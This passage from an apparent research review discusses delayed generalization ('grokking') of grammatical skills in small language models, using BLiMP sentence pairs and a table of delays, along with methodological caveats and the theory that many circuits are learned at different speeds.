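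They used BLiMP, a test in which a model should give a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. From each pair of sentences they took the shortest phrase that contains the error and the words needed to recognize it, along with the correct version, such as "Paula reference" and "Paula references". A pair counted as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. The delay is the number of training steps between reaching 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching 80% on the unexposed ones.

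| Type of grammar | Example of an incorrect sentence | Delay in steps | Runs with a significant delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner and noun | Raymond is selling this sketches. | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, first set | Paula reference Robert. | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, second set | The student perform. | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past forms | The mushroom gone bad. | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
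| Sentences with "there is" | There is willing to be a cat existing. | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

To test whether the delays were significant, Muckatira and colleagues randomly divided the same pairs 1,000 times into groups of the original sizes. These random groups rarely showed delays as long. The models' margin in favour of the correct sentences also grew over the same period, so the improvement is not an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

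These are five of the 67 sets in BLiMP. Muckatira and colleagues excluded sets that the model learned too early or too late, or that did not suit the method. Six were left, and one showed no delay. The results show that such delays exist but not how common they are.

The settings were close to ordinary pretraining, but the models had not fitted their training data. The loss on the web text was still falling, and 80% accuracy on a choice between two sentences is far from memorization. Exposure was also measured loosely, because a phrase counted as exposed even if it appeared only after the model had reached 80%, or only in its incorrect form. Phrases that appear in the training text probably also contain more common words, which would make those sentences easier from the start. The random groups control for the number of examples but not for this difference. Comparing exposed and unexposed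 phrases with equally common words would be more convincing.

The changes inside the models only partly resembled those in arithmetic. Attention from the critical word to the word it depends on increased in a few heads, and different heads mattered for different kinds of grammar. But the difference between the model's signals for correct and incorrect sentences spread over more directions after generalization, whereas Truong and colleagues found that a network's signals concentrated on fewer directions as it generalized in modular addition. The two groups measured different signals, so their results don't contradict each other, but a fall in the number of directions is evidently not a universal sign of generalization.

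### Many circuits instead of one jump

Varma and colleagues expected realistic tasks to involve many circuits, which a model learns at different speeds and which differ in efficiency. If a model learns 100 equally weighted skills, and each jumps from 0% to 100% accuracy at a different time, its average score rises in steps of one percentage point, which looks like a smooth curve. The theory could then be right about every skill even though the average score never shows grokking.

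The findings on language models fit this expectation. In OLMoE, performance improved at different times for different groups of questions. In the small models, it improved at different times for different kinds of grammar, while the overall loss fell smoothly. The gradual improvement on film and business reviews also fits, since no single circuit determines whether a review is positive.

But a smooth curve is weak evidence for this expectation, because it would also appear if each skill improved gradually and no circuit ever replaced another. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to isolate a skill in a language model, show that the model first relied on memorized cases, and then show that a circuit with larger logits for its norm replaced the memorization. Wang and colleagues came closest, using invented facts and a network trained for the purpose. The pretraining studies did not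 measure any circuit's efficiency.

The efficiency theory also suggests that delays should be short for common skills in pretraining. A model trained on billions of different sentences sees far more examples of subject-verb agreement than it could memorize efficiently, so training should favour the rule almost as soon as the rule's circuit can form. Longer delays are more likely for skills that few training texts require, where the number of examples may stay near or below the critical size for much of training. Muckatira and colleagues could not have detected such cases, because they excluded grammar that the models had not learned within 2,000 steps.
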